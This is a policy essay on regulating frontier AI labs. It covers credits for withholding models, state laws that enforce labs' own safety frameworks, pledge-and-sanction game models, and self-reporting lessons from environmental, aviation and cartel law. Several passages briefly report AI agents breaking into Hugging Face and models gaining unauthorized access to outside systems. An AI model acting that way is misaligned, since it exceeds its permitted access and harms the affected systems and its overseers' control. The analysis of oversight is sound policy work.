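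GAO gives an example of how a true claim can mislead. An electric company with four coal-fired plants replaces one plant's boiler with a cleaner gas-fired one and reports the drop in emissions. It then runs the other three plants for longer, and its total emissions rise. It can also be unclear who owns a reduction. When a household buys an efficient refrigerator, the manufacturer, the store, the electric company that offered a rebate and the household could all claim the same reduction.

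A historical baseline is easier to check than a projection, but it rewards companies for shrinking. A factory that loses half its customers cuts its emissions without trying, while a growing one can improve greatly and still earn nothing. Industry and its critics also disagreed about whether to credit cuts that would have happened anyway. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, told GAO that every reduction deserved some recognition and that restrictions would discourage participation. This is reasonable if recognition means praise, but if it means a share of a fixed budget, each allowance given for a cut a company already planned to make is one fewer for other companies.

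Voluntary programs also tend to attract the wrong participants, a problem known as adverse selection. A company knows its own plans better than the regulator does, so it joins when the regulator has overestimated what it would have done and stays out when the regulator has underestimated it. In the notation of Millard-Ball (2012), in *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading*, a participant that would have emitted *z* gains from cutting *q* when

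*p*(*b* − *z* + *q*) ≥ *c*(*q*),

where *p* is the price of a credit, *b* is the baseline and *c*(*q*) is the cost of the cut.

Suppose three labs plan to use 80, 100 and 120 units of training compute. The regulator cannot tell them apart and pays 10 for each unit below a common baseline. If cutting *q* units costs *q*²/4, any lab that takes part will cut 20 units, at a cost of 100:

| Lab's real plan | Baseline of 100: units cut | Credits earned | Baseline of 80: units cut | Credits earned |
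|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **60** | **20** | **20** |

With the higher baseline, a third of the credits reward no real cut. The lower baseline eliminates these false credits, but it also causes the second lab to drop out and halves the real cuts. The lab with the most ambitious plan, whose restraint might matter most, stays out under either baseline.

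Millard-Ball simulated this trade-off for a proposal to credit developing countries for reducing transportation emissions. In most scenarios, more than 75% of the credits went to reductions that would have happened anyway, and the resulting payments from rich countries could exceed $10 billion a year. These numbers depend on how hard it is to predict emissions in fast-growing countries, but predicting what an AI lab would otherwise have trained is hardly easier.

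Adverse selection has also occurred in practice. The US Acid Rain Program let some power plants opt in to its market for sulfur dioxide permits. Millard-Ball cites studies by Montero that found plants with generous baselines were more likely to join. Emissions rose as a result, and the loss to society exceeded the savings from cheaper cuts.

### Programs that did pay for early action

Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism paid for early action in developing countries, including projects that cut emissions before 2008. Its administrators tested each project for additionality, meaning whether it depended on the payment, but Millard-Ball cites several studies that found evidence that many would have gone ahead without it. Such a test does not reliably prevent payments to these projects when the applicant supplies most of the evidence.

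Other governments offered early credits under limits they had already adopted or announced. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1998 rule on nitrogen oxides gave states a fixed supplement pool of extra allowances, which they could award to plants that cut emissions before the deadline. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a cap on power plants in northeastern states, offered early reduction allowances for cuts in the years just before the cap began. Both programs added these allowances to the normal supply, so other companies did not pay for them directly, but this loosened the limit somewhat.

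Germany's first allocation plan under the European emissions market instead exempted plants that had already modernized from the general reduction in allowances. This was fairer to their owners, but it could not have influenced investments they had already made. Companies in all three programs had, or could soon expect, a market where they could use the benefit, whereas under S. 547 they would have had to bet on a future vote in Congress.

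### What a credit for AI restraint would need

Schneider and Ahonen (2015), in *Crediting early action*, divide the task into deciding which acts qualify, setting a reference level, and measuring and verifying the result. They warn that careless rules can raise total emissions and delay action. AI oversight could follow the same steps.

- The eligible act should be something a lab does to a particular model or training run. It could keep a finished model off the market, keep it away from its own researchers, or postpone a run for which it already has the chips. Publishing a policy should earn nothing.
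- The lab should file dated evidence within a week of its decision, including test results, the launch plan and the reason for the delay. To protect secrets, it could file only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the documents. A government could open such a registry before deciding whether to grant credits at all.
- The unit could be one day of restraint on a model above a set danger threshold. Lost revenue would measure the lab's sacrifice better, but the lab would supply the estimate. Days should stop counting once a competitor sells an equally dangerous model.
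- The counterfactual is the date on which the lab would otherwise have released the model. A cautious regulator would compare the lab's launch plan with its usual delay between final tests and release, and use the later date. If a lab finishes testing on April 1, plans a launch for May 10 and usually takes 60 days, the count starts on May 31. A release on August 29 then earns 90 days.
- Credits should expire after perhaps two years. That would prevent anything like the 17 credits for one old cut, and would keep a lab from saving up a reward for caution it no longer practices.

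If credit counts only the days until a competitor catches up, it would stop when a rival sells an equivalent model, which is when the lab loses the most customers. But extending the credit past that point would add very little safety, and the government could protect the public better by restricting the rival's model as well.

A credit could also lead a lab to train a hazardous model just to collect payment for withholding it. The payment should therefore be well below the cost of training such a model, and each lab should be able to claim it only once per generation of models.

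Credit is harder to assign when a lab keeps using a model that it withholds from the public. Suppose Lab R delays a release for 90 days while its own researchers use the model to build the next one. The delay helps if the main danger is criminals using the model to attack hospitals. But if the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, Lab R has prevented nothing and may have extended its lead, much like the electric company that ran its other plants for longer. The simplest solution is to count the two kinds of restraint separately. A lab that withheld a model from customers for 90 days and from its researchers for 14 would earn 90 days of credit for the first and 14 for the second.

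Delays often have commercial causes as well. If Lab R announces a safety hold from May 1 to July 30, but the chips it needs to serve the model arrive only on June 15, the hold delayed the release by 45 days, not 90. Safety and commercial motives are harder to separate when the model itself is defective. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing alignment tests, but a model that does not do what its developer intends may also be a poor product. One workable rule would count only the days after a model has met the lab's ordinary commercial standards for launch. Some sincere caution would then go uncredited, but it could still receive baseline protection, which does not require proof of additionality.

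A third difficulty is that a lab may restrict a model for publicity, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2 in 2019. Wanting attention should not disqualify a lab from credit, since withholding a dangerous model prevents the same harm whatever the motive. The lab could exaggerate the danger, however, so an outside evaluator should confirm what the model can do when the hold begins. The lab should also show that it turned away customers who were ready to pay.

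Even a genuine hold may not need a reward, because a lab for which *b* exceeds *c* will withhold the model without being paid. A regulator could not reliably identify such labs by asking each lab to bid the smallest payment it would accept for a 90-day hold, because a lab that was going to wait anyway can always bid lowest.

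## Laws that hold companies to their own safety promises

A lab can show that it withheld a model, but its safety framework is mostly promises about what it will do later. Until recently, a developer that broke those promises risked little more than embarrassment. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Because each company writes its own rules, legislators don't have to decide which precautions a fast-changing technology needs, but a company that sets stricter rules for itself also has more rules it could break.

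### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test slightly favors restraint, since a lab that sells very little may fall below it, but it also exempts a reckless lab that has not sold much yet.

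A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten topics. In it, the developer explains, among other things, how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law lets the developer decide what to commit to on each topic. For instance, the framework has to describe the developer's approach to outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum for what they test.

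Under SB 53, a developer may rewrite its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't have to warn anyone in advance, and no official has to accept its reasons. If a model fails a safety threshold on March 1, the law appears to let the developer loosen the threshold on March 2, release the model on March 3 and explain the change by April 1. The developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the release, so outsiders might notice sooner.

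Under SB 53, if a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception doesn't cover breaking the framework itself, so a lab that sincerely promised more than it could deliver can still be penalized, although a court could keep the penalty small.

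New York's RAISE Act originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for any after that, but lawmakers cut both amounts by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires slightly more than California's law does, because a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. It also gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, a change the governor signed in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

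Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's main addition to the shared template is a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
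| Revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

All three also require developers to report serious incidents, and none lets private citizens sue over a broken framework.

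### Why a stricter framework is riskier to publish

Suppose Lab X promises ten safety measures and keeps nine, while Lab Y promises three and keeps all three. Lab X takes three times as many precautions, but only Lab X violates a law against broken promises. An audit could add to Lab X's disadvantage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, requires auditors to describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and the company to publish a summary. Lab X's summary might report a deviation when Lab Y's would not.

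If a lab makes *n* promises, breaks each with probability *q* in a given year, and has a chance *d* of getting caught each time, its expected yearly cost is

*n × q × d × F,*

where *F* is the cost of a proven violation. Let *q* be 10%, *d* be 50% and *F* be $1 million. Ten promises then cost Lab X an expected $500,000 a year, compared with $150,000 if it had made only three.

These amounts are trivial for a frontier developer. At the revenue Fortune reported for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone should barely affect what such a company promises in writing. But a proven violation can also bring bad headlines, an investigation and evidence for other lawsuits. If these raised *F* to $200 million, the seven extra promises would cost Lab X an expected $70 million a year, and its lawyers would probably recommend deleting some of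 them.

Lab X would first delete the promises it is most likely to break, which are often the most ambitious. It might keep following the deleted measures, in which case the public would lose information but no immediate protection, but it could later drop them without anyone noticing. It could also merge ten precise promises into one vague one, since SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation.

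A lab that makes fewer safety promises may still end up safer if the law makes it keep them. Suppose Lab X used to make ten promises and had a 70% chance of keeping each one, so it carried out seven measures on average. If enforcement raises that chance to 95%, the public gains as long as Lab X still makes at least eight promises. Eight promises would yield 7.6 measures on average, while six would yield 5.7.

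### The allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

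OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber capabilities. It also said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This answer treats the newer framework as a description of existing practice, but SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks. The answer also leaves out loss of control, for which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment.

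The seriousness of the gap depends on what OpenAI did internally. If it assessed the danger of losing control and failed only to publish a tier, the violation is mostly procedural. If it did not assess that danger, it skipped a check on the kind of failure that had occurred in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Either way, a company that had never promised tiers would not have faced this allegation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of companies under the law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

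The allegation appears to remain unresolved. The California Department of Justice announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 15, the department announced a lawsuit against OpenAI (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53 (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

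However, the complaint does rely on OpenAI's promises. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models closely and test them in secure environments, and that the company broke its own internal policies. A company that had given no such assurances would be harder to accuse of misleading the public, but it could still face the nuisance claim, which concerns the danger itself. The case is a poor example of a law penalizing caution because the state is suing over an actual attack.

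### Whether frameworks have become weaker

If these laws discourage ambitious promises, frameworks should have become vaguer or weaker since California passed SB 53 in September 2025. The clearest possible example is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which took effect less than eight weeks after the law took effect. But Anthropic blamed its competitors rather than the law. It had also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the promise it dropped was not part of the compliance framework.

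Other evidence does not fit the theory well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written exceptions based on competitors' conduct into their frameworks by April 2025, five months before the governor signed SB 53. The companies may have anticipated regulation, but competition explains the exceptions at least as well. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI's legal document also covers a danger that its older framework leaves out, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

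The clearest change is that OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep one document to comply with the law and another for their wider safety policy. Separating them could be useful, because a lab can set ambitious goals in one document while limiting its legal exposure in the other. The separation could also let a lab take credit for promises no one can enforce. The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers shows how easily outsiders and companies can disagree about which document governs a release.

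This is not enough to conclude that the laws have weakened frameworks. A better test would be to count the specific, checkable promises in each framework before and after SB 53, and compare companies above the revenue threshold with those below it. Even this comparison might be inconclusive, because so few companies publish frameworks.

### The older experience with privacy policies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has policed companies' privacy promises since the late 1990s. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and treats breaking a privacy policy as deception. In its first internet privacy case, settled in 1998, it accused the web host GeoCities of misrepresenting how it used people's personal information. The FTC would have found it much harder to accuse a company that had made no promises.

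California then adopted a law that closely resembles SB 53. Since 2004, the law has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. It says what a policy must cover but sets few limits on what the policy may allow. Many privacy policies reserve broad rights to use and share data, which can reduce a company's legal risk.

AI frameworks may stay more substantive than website privacy policies because researchers, journalists and competitors read them closely, while hardly anyone reads a privacy policy. These readers will criticize a lab that publishes an obviously empty framework. But they may not notice that "we will test every model before release" has become "we test models as appropriate", especially in a long document.

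The FTC also developed ways to limit the problem. In 2004, it charged the education company Gateway Learning with unfairly applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. The equivalent for AI would be to hold a lab to the framework in force when it trained a model. The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has broken no promise, so companies cannot escape it entirely by promising less. An appeals court confirmed in 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, that this power covers poor data security.

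The FTC and SB 53 also penalize companies differently. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. Under this system, a company that makes an honest mistake gets a warning before it can face a large penalty for repeated deception. SB 53 has no warning stage, and its maximum penalty is far too small to deter a company of Facebook's size.

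### A model in which punishing broken pledges works

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which punishing only those who break a safety promise works better than punishing everyone who takes risks.

Two labs race through *W* steps of development toward a prize *B*. A careful lab moves at speed 1, and a careless one moves at a higher speed *s*. If both are equally fast, they share the prize. A careless lab has a probability *p* of a disaster, in which it loses everything. Careful labs pay a small cost, and both labs earn some income along the way, but these amounts hardly matter when the prize is large.

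Let the prize be worth 100 per step of development and let *s* be 1.5. Two careful labs earn 50 each per step. Two careless labs finish sooner and earn 75(1 − *p*) each, so they do better than two careful ones if

*p < 1 − 1/s,*

which is 33% here. A careless lab that races a careful one wins the whole prize and earns 150(1 − *p*), while the careful lab earns roughly nothing. If a lab thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, being careless pays better whenever

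*p < 1 − 1/(3s),*

or 78%. Han and colleagues call the three resulting regions III, II and I:

| Chance of disaster | Both careful, each earns | Both careless, each earns | Careless lab against a careful one | Best for the two labs together | What labs choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (region III) | 50 | 60 | 120 | Careless | Careless |
| 60% (region II) | 50 | 30 | 60 | Careful | Careless |
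| 90% (region I) | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Careful | Careful |

Only region II needs a regulator. Suppose the regulator cuts every careless lab's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. Careless labs now lose to careful ones, which solves the problem in region II. In region III, however, the same punishment makes both labs careful, so each earns 50 instead of 60. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing carelessness only when the chance of disaster is above 33%, but regulators rarely know the risks of a new technology that precisely.

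Alternatively, the regulator can let the labs decide whether to pledge to be careful. The pledge takes effect only if both labs make it, and the regulator punishes only a lab that pledges and then cheats. If only one lab offers to pledge, both race carelessly. In region II, each lab earns 50 if both pledge and 30 if either refuses, so pledging is the better choice. In region III, a lab that refuses earns 60, so both refuse and the regulator does not punish them. The labs make the correct choice in both regions, so the regulator does not need to know *p*.

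Han and colleagues simulated a population of labs that tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. In region III, most labs refused to pledge and took risks. In the lower part of region II, most pledged, kept their word and punished cheaters. At higher risks, most were careful without any pledge. When punishment was inefficient, some labs pledged and cheated, so the scheme depends on sanctions that actually slow cheaters down.

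### Whether AI labs meet the model's conditions

Labs in the model are willing to pledge because a pledge also binds their rival. Under SB 53, a lab's framework binds that lab however little its rival promises, so promising more does not make the rival more cautious. The White House accord is mutual but carries no penalty.

In the model, labs also have a reason not to refuse. If Lab Y refuses, Lab X races carelessly too, and Lab Y loses the benefit of a careful rival. The competitor clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic policies resemble this response, and nothing in SB 53 seems to prevent a lab from putting such a clause in its framework. OpenAI, however, promised to stay more protective than the careless rival, and the public should hope other labs would do the same. But a threat to become equally careless deters Lab Y from refusing only if Lab X is prepared to carry it out.

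The sanctions also differ. In the model, slowing a cheater from 1.5 to 0.5 makes it lose the race, whereas a $1 million penalty is a few minutes of revenue for a large developer. A ban on training new models for some months would be a much closer equivalent. The model also relies on labs detecting cheating quickly, which is doubtful when a framework covers tests and internal uses that outsiders cannot see.

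More seriously, the model counts only the racing labs' profits. In region III, carelessness raises the two labs' combined profit from 100 to 120. If it also causes more than 20 in expected damage to the public, it is worse for society than caution, even though the labs would still refuse to pledge. SB 53 targets incidents that could kill or injure dozens of people, most of whom would not work for a lab. The argument for leaving a lab alone because it never made a promise is therefore weakest for the risks these laws address.

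### Repairing the laws

**A statutory minimum** would deal with this directly by listing measures that every large developer must take, whatever its framework promises. Suppose the minimum is six measures, Lab Y's three are among them, and the one that Lab X missed is not. With a fine of $1 million per missed measure, the labs would pay:

| Rule | Lab X | Lab Y |
|---|---|---|
| Own promises only | $1 million | $0 |
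| Minimum only | $0 | $3 million |
| Minimum and own promises, at the same rate | $1 million | $3 million |
| Minimum at the full rate, promises above it at a tenth | $100,000 | $3 million |

The third rule treats Lab X better than Lab Y, but Lab X could still save $1 million by deleting the promise it cannot keep. Scaling the penalty to the minimum, as in the last row, mostly removes that incentive. It also reserves the heaviest penalties for labs that do too little, rather than labs that fall slightly short of an ambitious plan.

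The minimum is hard to write because it must be specific enough to require something substantial, but not so specific that it soon goes out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports one possible item: OpenAI asked the state to make developers monitor models for serious incidents while they are still in training or evaluation. The July attack had fallen outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. A monitoring duty would bind Lab Y even if its framework never mentioned monitoring. New York's regulator could perhaps require more detail under its existing powers, but a power to implement a disclosure law may not extend to prescribing safeguards.

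Lawmakers could also **separate aspirations from enforceable terms**. The state could enforce one part of a framework, while another part would list goals such as "we aim to withstand attacks by well-funded governments". Anthropic's revised policy already does something similar by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Labs might move everything into the second part, so the law could require at least one specific, checkable commitment on each of the ten topics. Auditors could also assess every lab against the same checklist, so that a lab that made three promises and kept them all would not look better than one that kept nine of ten.

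Notice periods would make it harder to weaken a safety framework just before a release. A lab could strengthen its rules immediately, but a weaker rule would take effect only 60 days after publication and would not apply to models already in training. But a lab may hesitate to try a new safeguard if it cannot quickly drop one that fails. The law could therefore let it adopt a safeguard for a stated trial period, after which the promise would lapse with no notice period. It could also let a lab replace a safeguard immediately if an independent auditor confirms that the new one protects at least as well.

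Smaller penalties for breaking promises above the minimum could let a lab attract recruits and customers with promises it never intended to keep. The existing ban on misleading statements can cover that case at the full penalty. Legislators would then only need to extend the ban's good-faith exception to promises above the minimum, so that a lab would owe no penalty if it seriously tried to keep such a promise and promptly admitted falling short.

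## Reporting problems without inviting punishment

A lab that promptly admits breaking a safety promise gives officials evidence they can use against it. Testing creates a similar problem, because the lab that looks hardest for flaws usually has the most to report. Suppose Lab R's model has 5 serious flaws, and the lab finds and publishes 4 of them. Lab N's model has 20, but the lab finds only 2 and publishes 1. Anyone who judges the models by their published flaws will conclude that Lab N's is safer.

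A regulator could compare flaws found per hour of testing instead of total flaws reported, but only if labs disclosed how they test. Anthropic reported four cases of its models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems. Without information about how labs test, those reports are little evidence that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than those of a company that reported none.

### When a company will report itself

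Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it pays to confess. Suppose a company has broken a rule, the regulator will catch it with probability *p*, and the fine is then *F*. Staying silent costs an expected *pF*, so a company that cares only about money reports itself only if the fine for reporters, *r*, is no higher:

*r ≤ pF.*

If a company has a 20% chance of being caught and faces a $1 million fine, *r*, the fine for a problem it reports itself, can be at most $200,000. Halving the fine would not be enough to persuade the company to report, since $500,000 is still far more than it expects to pay by keeping quiet.

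If the regulator charges companies that report themselves exactly $200,000, breaking the rule costs as much on average as it did before, so the discount does not encourage violations, but it does make enforcement cheaper. Suppose 30 of 100 companies break the rule, and the regulator inspects one company in five at $50,000 each. Once the 30 report themselves, the regulator only has to inspect a fifth of the other 70, and its inspection costs drop from $1 million to $700,000.

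The economist Arun Malik, who analyzed the problem independently in 1993, noted a drawback of self-reporting. The regulator inspects less often but has to impose penalties more often, because every reporter pays one. Innes added another argument for self-reporting in 1999. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) summarizes it as the point that, without self-reporting, companies have too little reason to repair damage before a regulator discovers it. For example, a lab that has kept quiet about a stolen model may also put off warning the people at risk, because the warning would reveal the theft.

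The basic formula leaves out the costs of reporting other than the fine. Suppose news of the violation would cost the company another $500,000 in lost customers and lawsuits, whether the company reported it or was caught. The expected cost of staying silent is then $300,000, while reporting costs $500,000 even if the regulator waives the whole fine. To give the company a reason to report, the regulator would also have to keep the report confidential or raise the chance of detection to at least one in three.

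### The decision to test

The violators in this model already know what they have done. An AI lab often has to run tests to find out, and the tests leave records. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the brewer Coors discovered, in a costly review of its own operations, that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines, although the state would never have known about the emissions without the review.

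In their model, a company that investigates itself is more likely to get caught, because regulators can find its documents or hear from its employees. Suppose a flaw in an AI model will cause $1 million in harm, and regulators have a 30% chance of catching the lab if it tested for the flaw and a 15% chance if it didn't. For a lab that knows about the flaw to take the full harm into account, the fine has to be about $3.3 million, since 30% of that is $1 million. But a lab that never tested then expects to pay only $500,000 in fines. If testing costs $200,000 and fixing the flaw costs $400,000, the public would want the lab to do both, since the $600,000 total is less than the harm, but the lab saves $100,000 by doing neither.

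Testing can also reveal a flaw that would cost more to fix than it causes in harm. The lab could reasonably leave such a flaw unfixed, but testing for it would have raised the lab's expected fine from $500,000 to $1 million.

Doubling the fine for labs that did not test would solve both problems, but regulators can rarely see who tested. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore propose three indirect methods:

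- The fine could depend on how the regulator found the violation. In their example, revealing documents turn up in 70% of the cases against companies that investigated themselves and 20% of the cases against companies that did not. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when the regulator has such documents and eight times the harm when it does not, both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, but the sums then do not balance.)
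- Companies could pay less for violations they disclose, since a company that has not looked has nothing to disclose. But a company might disclose only its minor violations in the hope that inspectors will then leave it alone.
- Companies could pay more for harms that they would have fixed if they had looked.

The last method seems the most useful for AI. If a lab skipped a cheap, standard test and its model then caused harm through an easily fixable flaw that the test would have revealed, the lab would pay extra. A regulator would need to keep a list of such tests up to date, and labs would probably neglect tests not on it.

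### Environmental violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in December 1995 to encourage companies to look for their own violations. EPA divides civil penalties into one part for the gravity of the violation and another that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays nothing for gravity. Among other things, it must

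- find the violation through a systematic program of audits,
- disclose it before the government or a plaintiff forces the issue,
- correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another, and
- cooperate with the agency throughout.

The original policy gave companies 10 days to disclose a violation after discovering it. EPA (2000) extended the deadline to 21 days, effective that May. A company that meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit still gets 75% off the gravity part of the penalty.

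Companies disclosed many violations under the policy, most of them minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA had found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17% of those the EPA had found. The average penalty, before any reduction for disclosure, was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in cases it took to court.

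The penalty formula may explain much of this. If gravity accounts for a share *x* of the fine, a company that reports pays *F*(1 − *x*), so reporting saves money only when *x* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. With a 20% chance of detection, gravity has to make up more than 80% of the fine. The telephone company GTE met that condition when it disclosed that it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. It paid the $52,264 it had saved by breaking the rule, and the EPA waived the other $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. But a factory that had saved $500,000 by not installing a filter and faced another $500,000 for gravity would pay $500,000 if it reported and an expected $200,000 if it did not.

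Pfaff and Sanchirico also consider whether companies disclosed minor violations to distract inspectors from major ones. They had no data to test this, but Stafford's later research on hazardous waste facilities makes it plausible. Stafford found in 2005 that audit policies seemed to improve compliance, and in 2007 that inspectors were less likely to visit facilities that had disclosed violations. Facilities with poor records gained the most from this.

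Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found that regulators paid less attention to companies that reported themselves. This was usually justified, because those companies later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. But in an earlier version of the research, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with a history of problems. This fits poorly with Stafford's finding that facilities with poor records gained the most, so it is unclear whether inspectors reduced their scrutiny of the right facilities. An AI regulator could avoid this risk by reducing the fine for a disclosed violation without promising fewer inspections.

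### Pilots' mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it waives the fine or suspension for pilots who broke the rule inadvertently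 and can prove they reported it to NASA within 10 days. It can still record the violation.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust the arrangement. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, since nobody knows how many pilots made it and didn't report it.

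The most useful part of this design for AI may be that one body learns from reports and a different body punishes. The design might not transfer perfectly, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier labs, so removing the name from a report about an unusual model would often not hide which company built it.

### Secret cartels

Since 1978, the US Justice Department has offered leniency to companies that confess to price-fixing. For the first 15 years, prosecutors had wide discretion and the department received only about one application a year. In August 1993, the department made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began, if the company met the stated conditions. It also made leniency possible after an investigation had started, and protected executives who confessed along with their company. Applications soon rose to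 more than one a month.

Companies were probably attracted partly by the certainty, since they could now work out in advance what a confession would bring. Because only one company could get leniency, they also raced to confess first. Suppose the department has a 20% chance of catching a cartel by itself, and each of two members thinks the other is 50% likely to confess. A company that stays silent then faces a 60% chance of punishment. If the fine is $100 million, it would pay up to $60 million to confess first, compared with $20 million if only the department could expose it.

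A rise in applications does not prove that there were fewer cartels, because applications could also rise if cartels became more common. The economist Nathan Miller addressed this in 2009 with a model of how cartels form and collapse, fitted to 20 years of US cases. He estimated that the 1993 reform cut the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the department's detection rate by 62%. These estimates depend on the model, since nobody can observe the cartels that were never caught.

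A lab that hides a dangerous test result usually has no partner who might confess first, so leniency alone would put less pressure on it to come forward. Its employees, or outside evaluators who have seen the result, could create some of the same pressure.

### Company forecasts

Forecasts raise a different problem, because a company can make one honestly and still be wrong. In the early 1990s, US companies complained that if they published an earnings forecast and missed it, shareholders would sue. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor, or protection from liability, for forecasts. Shareholders generally cannot win a suit if the company labeled the forecast as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the company knew it was false. The safe harbor covers only private suits, so the government can still act.

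In a 2001 study of several hundred computer and drug companies, the accounting researchers Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson found that more companies issued sales and earnings forecasts in the year after the act, and that companies issued more of them. Technology companies might have disclosed more anyway as share prices rose, but the increase was larger among companies at greater risk of lawsuits, which suggests that the act was at least partly responsible.

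A lab that publishes a forecast such as "our next model may be able to design a pathogen" could benefit from similar protection, whether the forecast overstates or understates the danger. But labs might then copy the standard warnings that fill company filings, which protect the company while giving readers very little information.

### What AI labs have to report

California already requires frontier developers to report the most serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. The text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) set out these rules:

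| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that it occurred |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who else may see it | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies; the office must consider sending it to the attorney general |
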